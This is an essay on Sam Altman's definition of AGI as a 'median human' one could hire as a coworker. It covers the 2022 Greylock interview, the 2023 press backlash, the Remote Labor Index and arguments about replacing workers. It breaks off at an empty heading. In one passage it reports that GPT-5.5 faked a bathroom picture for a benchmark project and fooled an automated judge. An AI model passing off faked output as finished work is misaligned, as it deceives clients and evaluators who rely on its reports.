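# Sam Altman's definition of AGI as a median human coworker, and its critics

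## What Altman said, and how it reached the public

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do a very wide range of intellectual work at about human level or above. Narrow AI, by contrast, includes systems such as a chess program that beats every living player but can do nothing else. In a January 2025 article about OpenAI, TIME noted that AGI has no universally accepted definition. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, wrote that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that "human level" is also vague, because the usual company definitions can be read to mean the best human at each task, a random human, or some average of everybody.

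AGI has been OpenAI's stated aim since Sam Altman, Elon Musk and four others founded it as a nonprofit in 2015. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, the year Altman became chief executive, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, formally defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. The term also had legal significance for a time, because AGI was a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, describes a September 2026 briefing for reporters on the model GPT-6 Astra by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said that the contractual trigger was gone, but still welcomed everyone to the "AGI era".

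Altman's own informal definition of AGI is a system equivalent to "a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". The median human is the one in the middle of a ranked group. Most people who know the phrase first saw it in late September 2023, when a magazine profile quoted it as a lapse in tone and a week of hostile coverage followed. Altman had used it thirteen months earlier, in longer remarks at an investors' summit.

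### The Greylock interview

Altman spoke at Intelligent Future, a one-day event that the venture capital firm Greylock held in August 2022. He was interviewed by Reid Hoffman, a Greylock partner and LinkedIn co-founder who sat on OpenAI's board until January 2023. Greylock released the conversation as a 37-minute podcast, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2022), on 13 September, and broadcast it again after ChatGPT had made Altman famous.

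The conversation took place in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and was mostly about business. The transcript in Hoffman, *AI for the Next Era*, starts with a question about what companies people could build on large language models. Altman predicted a serious challenge to Google's search engine, chatbots that would work this time, and start-ups that would tune other firms' models for fields such as medicine. He expected coding and research tools to make engineers and scientists perhaps twice as productive. He also thought experts were making one big mistake in assuming that such models would never add to human knowledge. The summit's speakers were AI researchers and entrepreneurs whose work involves hiring, which may be why he thought of a comparison with hiring.

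Altman defined AGI late in the video. In the chapter list, "Define AGI" starts at 27:19 and the next topic at 28:36, so the question and answer together took 77 seconds. The press later quoted the middle of his answer. Two machine-made summaries of the video, Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* and Glasp's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2022), paraphrase the parts before and after the quoted passage.

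Altman's answer was roughly that people mean different things by AGI, which causes confusion. For him, it means the equivalent of the median human you could hire. Such a system could do any work "you'd be happy with a remote coworker doing just behind a computer", including "learning how to go be a doctor" and "learning how to go be a very competent coder". Glasp paraphrases him as saying that AGI needs, above all, the meta-skill of learning to figure things out. He distinguished AGI from superintelligence, which would surpass the intelligence of all humans combined.

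The short version that everyone quotes leaves out most of this. "Behind a computer" excludes physical work, so the comparison is with a remote coworker. That makes the doctor an odd example, though Altman presumably meant studying medicine and making diagnoses, not performing surgery. The part about learning matters more, because the median person is neither a doctor nor a competent coder. Altman must have meant what an ordinary hire could become with training, not what one can do on the first morning. Anyone who hears only "median human" will picture a machine of middling skill, which is a much smaller claim.

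Altman was contrasting AGI with superintelligence, and he used the phrase for the lower of the two thresholds. He compared AGI to one ordinary colleague and superintelligence to all of humanity combined. On this reading, "median" keeps the threshold for AGI low.

Hoffman next asked about society over the coming 20 to 30 years. According to Video Highlight, Altman answered that the economic effects would be huge, and the conversation moved on to how to share wealth, who should have access to AGI systems and who should govern them. A few minutes later, the two men discussed creative work. They thought AI was mostly enhancing what people do for now, though it might eventually take some jobs. The effects on people therefore came up soon after the definition, although this would not satisfy a critic who dislikes its wording.

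### Weil's profile

The phrase reached a general audience through features writer Elizabeth Weil's profile of Altman, *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*, which New York Magazine published on 25 September 2023. It ran in the print issue of 25 September to 8 October as *The Oppenheimer of Our Age*. The profile opens with Altman on stage in San Francisco beside Jack Kornfield, a well-known Buddhist teacher who has come to vouch for his good heart. Weil asks how safe anyone should feel with Altman deciding how AI enters their lives.

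The phrase "median human" appears early in Weil's profile, in a passage about Altman's strengths and failings, largely as he sees them. He had admitted to being "pretty disconnected from the reality of life for most people". Weil added her own criticism, that he is "on occasion, tone-deaf", and gave the phrase as an example. She noted that many others in the "tech bubble" talk the same way. The next paragraph returns to the stage scene with Kornfield.

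Weil used the quotation only as an example to support a remark about tone. She didn't argue in that passage that the definition was wrong, or that Altman had announced a plan to replace anybody, and she didn't say where or when he had said it. Since she had interviewed him at OpenAI's office in late August 2023, readers could easily assume that he had said it to her. IBTimes UK, for example, reported that the comments came from "a recent interview".

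### A week of coverage

The first outlet to report on the profile left out the phrase "median human". *Even OpenAI's Sam Altman is startled by how powerful he's become* (Pringle, 2023), published in Fortune on 26 September, focused on Altman's surprise at his own rise. It even mentioned the scurvy he gave himself through overwork as a young founder.

Insider made the phrase the subject of an article and asked academics for comment, including Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, who called the comparison "a bit offensive". The institute's notice of the article, *Tech bros like OpenAI's Sam Altman keep obsessing* (2023), is dated 28 September. Futurism published *Sam Altman Says He Intends to Replace Normal People With AI* (2023) a day later.

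Altman had said nothing like this in either the profile's quotation or the longer one. The body of the article was more cautious than its headline. Futurism wrote that it "really sounds like" Altman wants to replace normal people's work, and that losing your job to AI was "one way to interpret his comments". This Week Health shared the article under the same title but left out the hedge, telling its readers that Altman views AGI as replacing "median human" workers.

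By 2 October the phrase was circulating separately from the profile. That day Jon Lam, a campaigner against the scraping of artists' work, posted that it had eugenic and classist overtones, and Lifeboat's *OpenAI CEO says hiring AGI as a co-worker is a possibility* (2023) reposted a news item that was mainly about the anger rather than the profile. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire* embeds Lam's post, so it can't be earlier than that day. Later in October Jeffrey Funk, a writer on technology bubbles, criticized the phrase in Mind Matters' *Why Are We Obsessed With How Smart AI Is?* (2023), mainly for being vague.

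Within four days, news coverage had turned a remark about manners into a statement of intent. It added very little new information apart from the longer quotation about the doctor and the coder, which Insider had found elsewhere. The coverage went wrong with that quotation.

### Two errors worth correcting

The smaller error is that the Oxford Internet Institute's notice, Lifeboat and IBTimes UK all place the profile in the New Yorker. It ran in New York magazine, as Fortune, Futurism and Mind Matters reported. The names are easy to confuse, and a 2016 New Yorker interview with Altman by Tad Friend, which Weil quotes, may have added to the confusion.

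The other error has done more harm because it sends anyone looking for the context to the wrong conversation. Futurism and IBTimes UK, both citing Insider, attribute the doctor-and-coder quotation to a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. There was no such interview. Altman first appeared on the podcast in March 2023, when he and Fridman discussed the newly released GPT-4. Weil's profile, the article under discussion, also dates that appearance to March.

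Either the year or the podcast must therefore be wrong, and the podcast is more likely to be. Video Highlight's summary of the Greylock answer includes the clause about the remote coworker almost word for word, directly after the median human. Glasp includes the competent coworker and the emphasis on learning at the same point. Neither mentions the doctor or the coder, so the match is incomplete, but in the press quotation those examples directly follow the remote coworker in the same sentence. The Greylock interview also took place in 2022, the year Insider gave. Altman may have repeated himself to Fridman the following spring, but the simplest explanation is that the quotation came from the Greylock interview and was attributed to the wrong interviewer.

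Reid Hoffman, who almost certainly prompted Altman's remark, appears in the IBTimes UK article as one of OpenAI's founders, though Weil's list of founders leaves him out. Mind Matters joined the short and long quotations without giving a separate source for the long one, but its version is probably the closest to what Altman's audience heard in 2022.

### A habit of speech

Altman probably described AGI this way several times, though the 2022 Greylock interview is the firmest instance. Weil wrote in her profile that he "uses" the phrase, which suggests a habit. In January 2023, eight months before the profile, the blogger Daniel Miessler reported in *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means* that Altman had said multiple times that AGI is a competent coworker, and had specifically tied this to a median IQ.

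Miessler's post also shows how the idea came across before anyone was angry about it. He understood Altman to mean a solid performer, well short of a star programmer or a Mozart, whom an employer could train to do anything. He didn't treat the comparison as an insult to median people, and his one quibble was about the numbers. Median IQ is 100 by definition, and Miessler guessed that a competent coworker in higher-end knowledge work would need an IQ closer to 120.

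Others used the term "median human" too. Futurism found it on many AI blogs and in a CNBC guide to talking about AI like an insider. It also quoted the blog of a start-up called Snippet, which expected an AGI to have the abilities of the median human and the potential to become an expert. This is close to Altman's point about the doctor and the coder. IBTimes UK reported the outrage over the word "median", then ended its article with a McKinsey forecast that AI would reach the median level of human performance by 2030, without commenting on the term.

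## The case for defining AGI by whether you would hire it

A strength of Altman's definition is that it lets people judge a machine as an employer judges a new colleague, by the work. The employer doesn't need to know how the colleague's brain produces that work or what consciousness is. If people judge machines this way, they can agree on whether one is AGI even if they disagree about whether machines think. The blog essay *Beyond the Turing Test* similarly replaces the question of whether AI can think with whether it can "hold down a job".

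People also already know how to use this standard. Most adults have worked with other people and can tell which colleagues they would keep. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, instead starts from a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. The taxonomy can show where a system is weak, which a hiring decision can't. But someone first has to decide what cognition consists of, which a manager doesn't need to do to judge a coworker.

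A hiring test also helps with an old problem in the field, that people stop calling something intelligent once a computer can do it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*, Altman remarks that many people ten years earlier would have accepted GPT-4 as AGI, and that now it's "a nice little chatbot or whatever". A hiring test is a steadier standard because jobs change much more slowly than opinions about what counts as real intelligence.

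The idea is older than OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". As the Foresight Institute quotes him, programs would have to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and the fraction of those jobs they could do would measure progress. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, lists this test among several working definitions. MIRI considers it even more demanding than another on the list, Ben Goertzel's robot student test, which requires a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree.

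Nilsson's version has two advantages over Altman's. It gives a fraction, so it can measure partial progress, and it refers to jobs, so nobody has to choose which human to compare the system with. Altman's version has the advantage of counting the ability to learn a new job, as he made clear in the Greylock interview with his examples of the doctor and the coder. A program with 500 occupations built in might do well on Nilsson's test but be unable to do a 501st, whereas an ordinary new hire would ask somebody how to do it.

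Hiring does depend on things other than ability, such as price, liability and whether the law requires a licensed human. A mediocre system would get plenty of work at a hundredth of the usual wage, and a hospital might not hire even an excellent one. The definition works better if the test is whether a reasonable employer would accept the work, leaving price and law aside.

### Median of whom?

Brent Mittelstadt and Jeffrey Funk both found the word "median" in Altman's definition vague. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had to deal with the same problem in *Levels of AGI* (2023). *AGI*, a briefing from the AI evaluation organisation METR, summarizes their scale, which runs from "Emerging", which matches unskilled humans at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", which outperforms every skilled human. The level above Emerging, "Competent", requires a system to reach at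 least the median of skilled adults.

"Skilled" is the most important word there. Morris and colleagues also measure breadth separately from performance. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of their table that ranks the chess computer Deep Blue as a "Virtuoso", at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but only as narrow AI. Altman's short phrase mentions neither skill nor breadth.

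In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, ten are translators, ten others are tax accountants, another ten are programmers, and the remaining 970 practise none of these trades. Each person has a score in each trade, equal to the percentage of ordinary jobs in which a client would accept their work. In every trade, the ten practitioners score 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 95. Everyone else scores zero, which underrates amateurs but simplifies the arithmetic.

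If "median" means the median of all adults on each task, the bar for translation is zero. When the 1,000 adults are ranked by skill at translation, the median lies between the 500th and 501st, and neither can translate. The bar is also zero for tax and programming, so a system that can't do any of these tasks would meet it. A higher percentile hardly helps, because the adult at the 98th percentile ranks about 20th, behind all ten translators, and can't translate either.

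Now suppose "median" means the median practitioner of each trade. The fifth and sixth of the ten practitioners score 70 and 75, so a system has to score 72.5 in all three trades. Five translators still beat it at translation, but each of the 1,000 people loses to it in at least two of the three trades. Even the best translator, who scores 95 in translation, scores zero in the other two. A system that matches the median practitioner in every trade is therefore a far more capable all-round worker than any person alive, and the gap widens with every trade added.

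The remaining reading is that the median human is someone of median general ability who could learn a trade, given years. Suppose the person who ranks 500th trains for four years in whichever trade the employer needs and ends up at 55. The bar is then 55 in one trade, after training. This reading best fits the Greylock remarks. One person could meet that standard, but software can be copied. Three copies trained in three trades would score 55 in each, and together they would cover more ground than any one of the 1,000 people. Miessler recognized this in January 2023, when he noted that an employer could "hire" a thousand copies.

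Miessler's quibble about IQ applies to this last reading. He thought skilled work needs an IQ of 120, which roughly 9% of people reach on the usual scale. If he's right, the standard should be around the 90th person in the group, not the 500th. His figure is only a guess, and it is more plausible for law than for data entry. But many people would fail to become doctors however long they trained, so Altman's own example doesn't fit his standard of a median human.

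The objection applies to the word "median" but doesn't undermine the hiring test. An employer who needs a programmer hires someone who can program, regardless of how that person ranks among adults in general. Miessler also expected AI systems to spend "little or no time" at 100 or 120 before going far beyond both. If he is right, the choice between the two numbers would matter for a few months at most.

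### Did Altman raise the bar?

Altman changed his wording over the next few years. In the conversation that The Decoder reported, which took place before GPT-5, he appeared with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. She defined AGI as a system that generalizes well enough to do people's work across a wide range of fields. Altman expected AI to take over average services first while human experts stayed ahead in their own fields, which is close to his idea of the median coworker. He also thought people would have to agree on a definition within a decade, if not sooner.

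In January 2025, Altman gave Bloomberg a higher standard. The forum user engine (2025) linked to the interview in *Interview With OpenAI's Sam Altman*, and another reader pasted in Altman's answer. Altman started with a system that can do "what very skilled humans in important jobs can do", then asked whether that meant the full job or part of it, and whether the comparison was with the best people in a field or the 98th percentile. He had no precise answers, but he thought many people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if a company could hire it remotely as "a great software engineer".

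The sentence about very skilled humans depends on that forum reader's copy. The copy is probably accurate, because Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, quoted the same answer starting from a later point, and the two versions match almost word for word where they overlap. Keegan also reported that Altman admitted to moving the goalposts. In the quotation Altman only asks himself questions, but his standard had changed. For the invented group, the standard for programming rose from 55 or 72.5 to about 90.

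The definition also became narrower. In 2022 Altman wanted a system that could learn anything a remote coworker does. His 2025 example covers only programming, the trade in which AI was already strongest. A system that was great at programming but couldn't learn bookkeeping would count as "AGI-ish" but fail the older definition. In the same interview Altman said that some people would call each of OpenAI's five levels of progress AGI. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he hoped the levels would replace the yes-or-no question with something more specific.

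A month later, in his essay *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman again compared AI to a coworker, this time a less experienced one. The essay calls AGI "a weakly defined term" and describes it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Altman imagines a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years at a top company could do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and be surprisingly bad at some things. He calls it a "real-but-relatively-junior virtual coworker" and asks readers to imagine a million of them, in every field of knowledge work.

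Altman presented this agent as one of the systems then on their way that "start to point to" AGI, not as his definition of AGI. Although he calls it a junior colleague, it is modeled on an engineer at a top company, who is well above the median adult and probably above the median programmer. His definition had gone back to "human level", which could mean almost any of the standards above.

By the summer of 2025, Altman was losing patience with the question of what AGI is. At a conference in June, he said the answer mostly "doesn't matter" and that the same person will often define AGI differently (AI Magazine, 2025), as he had himself. In August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" (Newsio, 2025). *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) compared this with his claim in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI.

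The bar for AGI rose in January 2025 but didn't keep rising. Altman never permanently replaced the coworker definition with a stricter one.

### Putting agents to work

While Altman was giving up on the term "AGI", others built something close to his test. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, mostly through the job platform Upwork, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, video games and data analysis. The 358 freelancers they recruited to supply projects had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours, and a few had taken over 100.

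An AI agent receives the client's brief and accompanying files and must deliver finished work. Three human evaluators compare each result with the professional's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which it does at least as well as the professional.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, successfully completed six of 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991. An employer would not need a theory of intelligence to spot many of the failures, such as corrupt files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

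In less than eight months, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 raised the rate to 15.8% (38 of 240 projects), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, so 15.8% probably understates what the best agents can do now.

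Better models account for only part of the increase. For the run with Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety supplied a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. This setup complicates comparisons between models, but it matters less for a hiring test, since human employees also get equipment and have their work reviewed. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project, compared with a median human price of $200.

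The index also offers some evidence that people can apply such a standard consistently. Mazeika and colleagues found that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, although nearly all the early work was bad, and judges who rejected everything would have agreed perfectly. An automated judge did much worse on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when humans passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed.

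### What a single project leaves out

Fable 5's score of 15.8% compares it with experienced specialists, a different one on almost every project, so it doesn't mean that Fable 5 is 15.8% of a median coworker. The projects fall into 23 categories of work. If each category held the same number of projects, a freelancer who was excellent in one category and useless in the rest would complete about 4% of them. Fable 5 is already well past that kind of specialist in breadth, much like the system in the invented example. If the median is that of all adults, Fable 5 passed it long ago.

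Human freelancers would not score 100% either, because each project is judged against one finished piece of work that a client had paid for, and a second competent freelancer with the same brief would sometimes fall short of it. But most employers would let go of a specialist whose work they had to reject five times out of six. A system that does 16% of projects well may still be worth buying if the employer can tell in advance which 16%, but that is hard. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that took humans longer. They finished in minutes some work that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music.

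More importantly, the index measures very little of what makes somebody a coworker. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that require a team, such as project management. They did so for practical reasons, since a benchmark needs to give every agent the same brief. But as a result, the index doesn't test whether an agent asks a sensible question when the brief is unclear, or tells a colleague that the work will be late.

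Altman drew a similar line in June 2023. Fortune (2023) reported his view that AI would progress from ten-minute tasks to hour-long ones, while a person would still have to work out "How is this all going to fit together?" He added that AI might eventually learn to do that too. METR includes this ability in its definition of AGI, which requires expert-level work, including complex projects lasting months, whereas most projects in the index would be finished within a week.

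Learning, the best part of the definition, is missing too. Each project comes complete and is independent of the others, so an agent gets no credit for doing the fortieth floor plan better than the first. In August 2025, Altman acknowledged that GPT-5 couldn't yet learn continuously on its own (Sun, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance*). Testing for learning would mean giving a system a job it had never done, leaving it there for a year with ordinary colleagues, and then asking them whether they wanted it to stay.

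## The criticism that it treats workers as replaceable

Critics in September 2023 raised several complaints that need different answers. One was that Altman's wording was insulting, which could be true even if his definition is sound. Another was that the definition might point toward mass unemployment, a concern that more tactful wording would not resolve.

### "Median human" as an insult

Mittelstadt told Insider that he found the comparison and the terminology "concerning". Futurism, in the article that The WinePress reposted, called the phrase a "robotic tech bro version of 'Average Joe'" and found it dehumanizing to quantify people that way. In the post that IBTimes UK embeds, Lam argued that AI executives use such language as a tactic to keep the public from caring about the people they "aim to destroy and displace".

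Altman's phrase "median human" seems to rank people themselves, because he didn't say what he was ranking them by. The word "median" isn't offensive by itself, and newspapers often report the median wage, which ranks only wages, without drawing complaints. "The work of a median office employee" would have made much the same point and probably wouldn't have drawn objections.

Lam's mention of eugenics sounds exaggerated, since Altman proposed nothing about who should have children, but it has some basis. Several early promoters of IQ testing were eugenicists, and Miessler reported that Altman had tied his definition to a median IQ. The claim about a tactic is harder to believe, because Altman was speaking to investors, not to the public.

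Insider also spoke to Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge. He said that current systems can reach typical human performance and that this is "not problematic in itself". He added that people get "more touchy" when the talk turns to intelligence, and that they have some good reasons. Futurism introduced him as a second critic who agreed with Mittelstadt, but he disagreed with Mittelstadt about the comparison itself. Shevlin's view is more convincing, because a client who compares a translator's work with a machine's doesn't insult the translator, even if the comparison may upset her.

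Other remarks by Altman have also drawn criticism. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*, he drew a backlash for suggesting that many of the office jobs AI might eliminate were "not real work" compared with farming. In February 2026, at a summit in India, a reporter asked him about the natural resources AI consumes, and he talked about what it takes to "train a human". An article that Kritik Bakis reposted as *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026) objected that this puts people and machines on equal terms. That complaint is fairer than the one about "coworker", because "train" applies an engineering term to raising a child, while "coworker" only flatters a machine by describing it as a person.

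Better manners would settle all of this, and OpenAI would go on building the same systems.

### Performance and intelligence

Mittelstadt's other argument is stronger. He told Insider that inferring a machine's intelligence from its performance is "a hugely problematic leap", because it credits "mechanistic models" with agency, comprehension, cognition or reasoning.

The inference is roughly that a system that produces work as good as a typical person's must understand, because a person needs understanding to produce that work. This doesn't follow, because a machine may get the same result in a different way. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies better than any accountant without understanding anything about money.

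But Altman's definition doesn't need the leap, since it asks only whether you'd be happy with the work.

Part of the confusion came from a paraphrase. Futurism wrote that Altman hoped AGI would have "roughly the same intelligence" as a median human, but "intelligence" is Futurism's word, and in the quotation that follows Altman mentions only hiring. Altman is partly responsible too, because the term he was defining contains the word "intelligence", and he added to the confusion if he also talked about IQ.

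When an employer has to guess how an AI system will handle untested work, a good sample of its work is weaker evidence than a good sample from a person. A freelancer who sends a client an attractive picture of a bathroom has almost certainly designed the bathroom, but when GPT-5.5 sent one for the Remote Labor Index, it had faked the picture. Anyone who applies a hiring test to AI therefore has to test it more widely than a human applicant.

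Mittelstadt also called the median person "an intentionally vague concept". It is vague, because "median" can be read in different ways, but naming a group and a task removes most of the vagueness. There is little sign that Altman meant it to be vague. He offered the phrase at Greylock because people were using "AGI" to mean different things.

### People as economic output

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Noema, May 2024) that OpenAI's definition of AGI is already doing harm, even if no machine ever meets it. She was criticizing the Charter's phrase "economically valuable work", not the median human. On her account, researchers used to define AGI as the equal of a human mind, and OpenAI pulled a "bait-and-switch" by counting only what markets pay for. Under that definition, she argued, a machine needs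 only to out-produce a person to count as superhuman, and playing with a child no longer counts as intelligent behavior.

Vallor thinks this changes how people see themselves. She writes that if you tell a large audience that ChatGPT is only generating likely patterns of words, someone will probably answer in all seriousness, "But so are we." At a conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, how a system without empathy or self-reflection could be superhuman. He asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine.

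Her history is a little too simple, since Nilsson proposed judging AI by paid jobs in 2005, thirteen years before the Charter. A threshold for machines also doesn't have to cover everything that matters about people, just as a driving test can leave out kindness without implying that drivers have none. Still, her objection applies more to Altman's phrase than to the Charter, which compares machines with humans at work, because Altman describes a person only by what an employer would want.

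Vallor would happily give AI drudgery such as tax forms, environmental cleanup and infrastructure maintenance. Her complaint is separate from the fear of replacement, because it would stand even if everybody kept their job.

### Replacement as a goal

Most people would use a definition of AGI to recognize it, but OpenAI exists to build AGI, so the definition also describes its product, and it's fair to ask who would buy it.

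The journalist Brian Merchant (2024), in *AI Generated Business*, a report for the AI Now Institute, answers that they are managers who want to spend less on wages. He starts with a 2019 interview in which Altman said OpenAI had no idea how it would make money and planned to ask the AGI once it had built one. The audience laughed. Merchant then follows the term through OpenAI's announcements. "AGI" became central in the Charter of April 2018, two months after OpenAI announced Elon Musk's departure, and it was in the headline of the July 2019 announcement that Microsoft was investing $1 billion.

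OpenAI needed revenue quickly after ChatGPT, and Merchant argues that promising to automate labor was the clearest way to get it. In July 2024 the company announced five levels of progress, the highest of which was AI that can do the work of a whole organization. Merchant compares this to the fully automated factory that owners have dreamed of since the industrial revolution. He thinks even the warnings about AGI help sales, because executives are attracted to a product that might be all-powerful. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) likewise argues that fear of AGI has accelerated the industry.

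Merchant's evidence from timing is loose. By his own account, OpenAI and Microsoft announced their $10 billion deal in January 2023 without mentioning AGI. His evidence about customers is also mixed. OpenAI's largest client, the consulting firm PwC, had bought licenses for 101,000 users, and a firm about to replace its staff would be unlikely to buy them licenses first. But he is right that the audience matters, and it matters at least as much for the coworker definition as for the Charter, because Altman was talking to investors.

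The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) made a more careful argument in *The Turing Trap*, months before the Greylock interview. He distinguishes substitution, where a machine replaces a worker, from augmentation, where it makes the worker more productive. A firm that can't do without a worker has to share its earnings with that worker and listen to them. Much of this bargaining power comes from knowledge in the worker's head, which nobody else can own. Once a machine has the same knowledge, the machine's owner controls that knowledge. The trap in the title is that the economy might then grow enormously, and a government might share out the gains, but the people receiving them would have little power to stop anyone from ending the arrangement.

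Brynjolfsson thinks there is too much encouragement to replace workers with machines. Engineers like to copy human skills because they already know the task is possible. Managers see labor as their biggest cost and can swap in machines one task at a time. The American tax system also encourages replacing workers. In 2021, the top federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains.

He also thinks replacing workers offers the smaller benefit. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, the Greeks would have had endless leisure, but they would still have had clay pots and bloodletting. Their health and living standards would have been nowhere near modern levels, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services.

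A median coworker is the sort of target he warns about, because a system reaches it by matching people at work they already do. The Remote Labor Index has the same bias, since an agent scores by finishing a project alone and gets no credit for making a freelancer twice as fast. Engineers who aim at either will tend to build substitutes for workers, even if nobody at their company wants to put anyone out of work.

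### From "could be hired" to "will replace workers"

Suppose a system met Altman's definition tomorrow. Several more things would have to happen before it replaced people on a large scale.

To replace workers, an AI agent would have to be cheaper than they are, counting its failures. In the Remote Labor Index, the median human price for a project was $200. A client could try an agent first on a $200 project and pay a freelancer if the agent fails. The client would save money only if running the agent and checking its work cost less than $200 times the agent's success rate. Fable 5 succeeded 15.8% of the time, which puts the limit at about $32, while the Center for AI Safety's budget allowed up to $150. An agent that cost the full $150 would have to succeed 75% of the time to break even. An AI that matched a median coworker would fail much less often than Fable 5 did, but Altman's definition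 doesn't include a price.

Replacing workers on a large scale would also require enough copies of the AI. One copy would have little effect on the labor market, but ten million would transform it, and the number that can run depends on the supply of chips and electricity. Copies would also affect people who kept their jobs, because few clients will keep paying $200 for work they can get for $20.

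Such a system would replace workers only if employers chose to use it that way. One accounting firm might dismiss half its staff, while another with the same system might keep everybody and take on clients it used to turn away. Brynjolfsson's example is Amazon, which could have put robot cashiers in bookstores but instead changed how people find and buy books. He also notes that most jobs include tasks that are hard to automate. A radiologist has 26 tasks besides reading mammograms, such as comforting a worried patient. In 2018, he and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. But that was before ChatGPT, and a system that met Altman's definition could do even the hard-to-automate tasks in any job done wholly at a computer.

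Demand for new work, the usual reason for optimism about automation, might not protect workers from Altman's AGI. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much farther in an hour, and airlines employed more pilots because so many more people flew. Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that 60% of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. People got those jobs because machines couldn't do them. Altman's AGI could learn a new computer job about as well as an ordinary person, so it could take the new jobs too. That would leave people with physical work, work that customers want a human to do, and work in which a person with AI does better than AI alone.

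Altman's definition doesn't specify what AGI would cost, how many copies would run or what employers would do with it. But it does require that AGI can learn, which weakens the most familiar reassurance about jobs, that new kinds of work will replace the old, because AGI could learn the new work too.

### Altman's answers

Altman discussed job losses before Weil's profile appeared. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate panel that GPT-4 would "entirely automate away some jobs" and create new ones "that we believe will be much better", as Capelouto (2023) reported in *OpenAI CEO says AI chatbots will 'entirely automate away some jobs'*. The promise of "new and much better jobs" that IBTimes UK quoted without a source probably comes from this testimony. Fortune reported that an interviewer in India asked him that June whether people who do rote work should worry. Altman again predicted better jobs,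 though he admitted they were "difficult to imagine".

At the Senate hearing, Altman also described ChatGPT as "good at doing tasks, not jobs", according to CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT*. That was a reasonable reassurance about ChatGPT in 2023, but it would not apply to AGI as he defines it, because a coworker does a job.

By March 2026 Altman sounded less confident. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reported his remarks at an infrastructure summit on 11 March. Altman said that capitalism had depended on a balance of power between labor and capital, and that this changes "if it's hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI. This is close to Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power. Altman didn't think anyone knew what to do about the change. He also complained that nearly every company making layoffs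 blames AI, whether or not AI is the reason.

In a post on X later that spring, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people, not to build "entities to replace them". He may well mean it, but a tool's maker doesn't decide how employers use it. Neowin gives the example of King, the company behind Candy Crush, which laid off developers who had just finished building AI tools to generate the game's levels.

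On 26 May Altman told a bank's conference in Sydney that he was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office jobs, because he had expected AI to eliminate more of them by then. He explained, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026), that he had let an AI answer his messages as "Sam's AI", then went back to answering some himself because people care about dealing with people. Answering messages is a good example of work that an employer wouldn't hand over to a machine even if the machine might do it well enough. It's also an unusual example, since few people care whether a person or a machine reconciles their invoices.

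In *Built for broad benefit*, published on 8 June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that full automation would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. The first goal they list is an automated AI researcher, so OpenAI's own researchers would be among the first to have their work automated. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* presented the post as a retreat, because the company had earlier aimed for fully autonomous AI research by March 2028 and now expected AI to work "in tandem" with its staff.

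### Jobs so far

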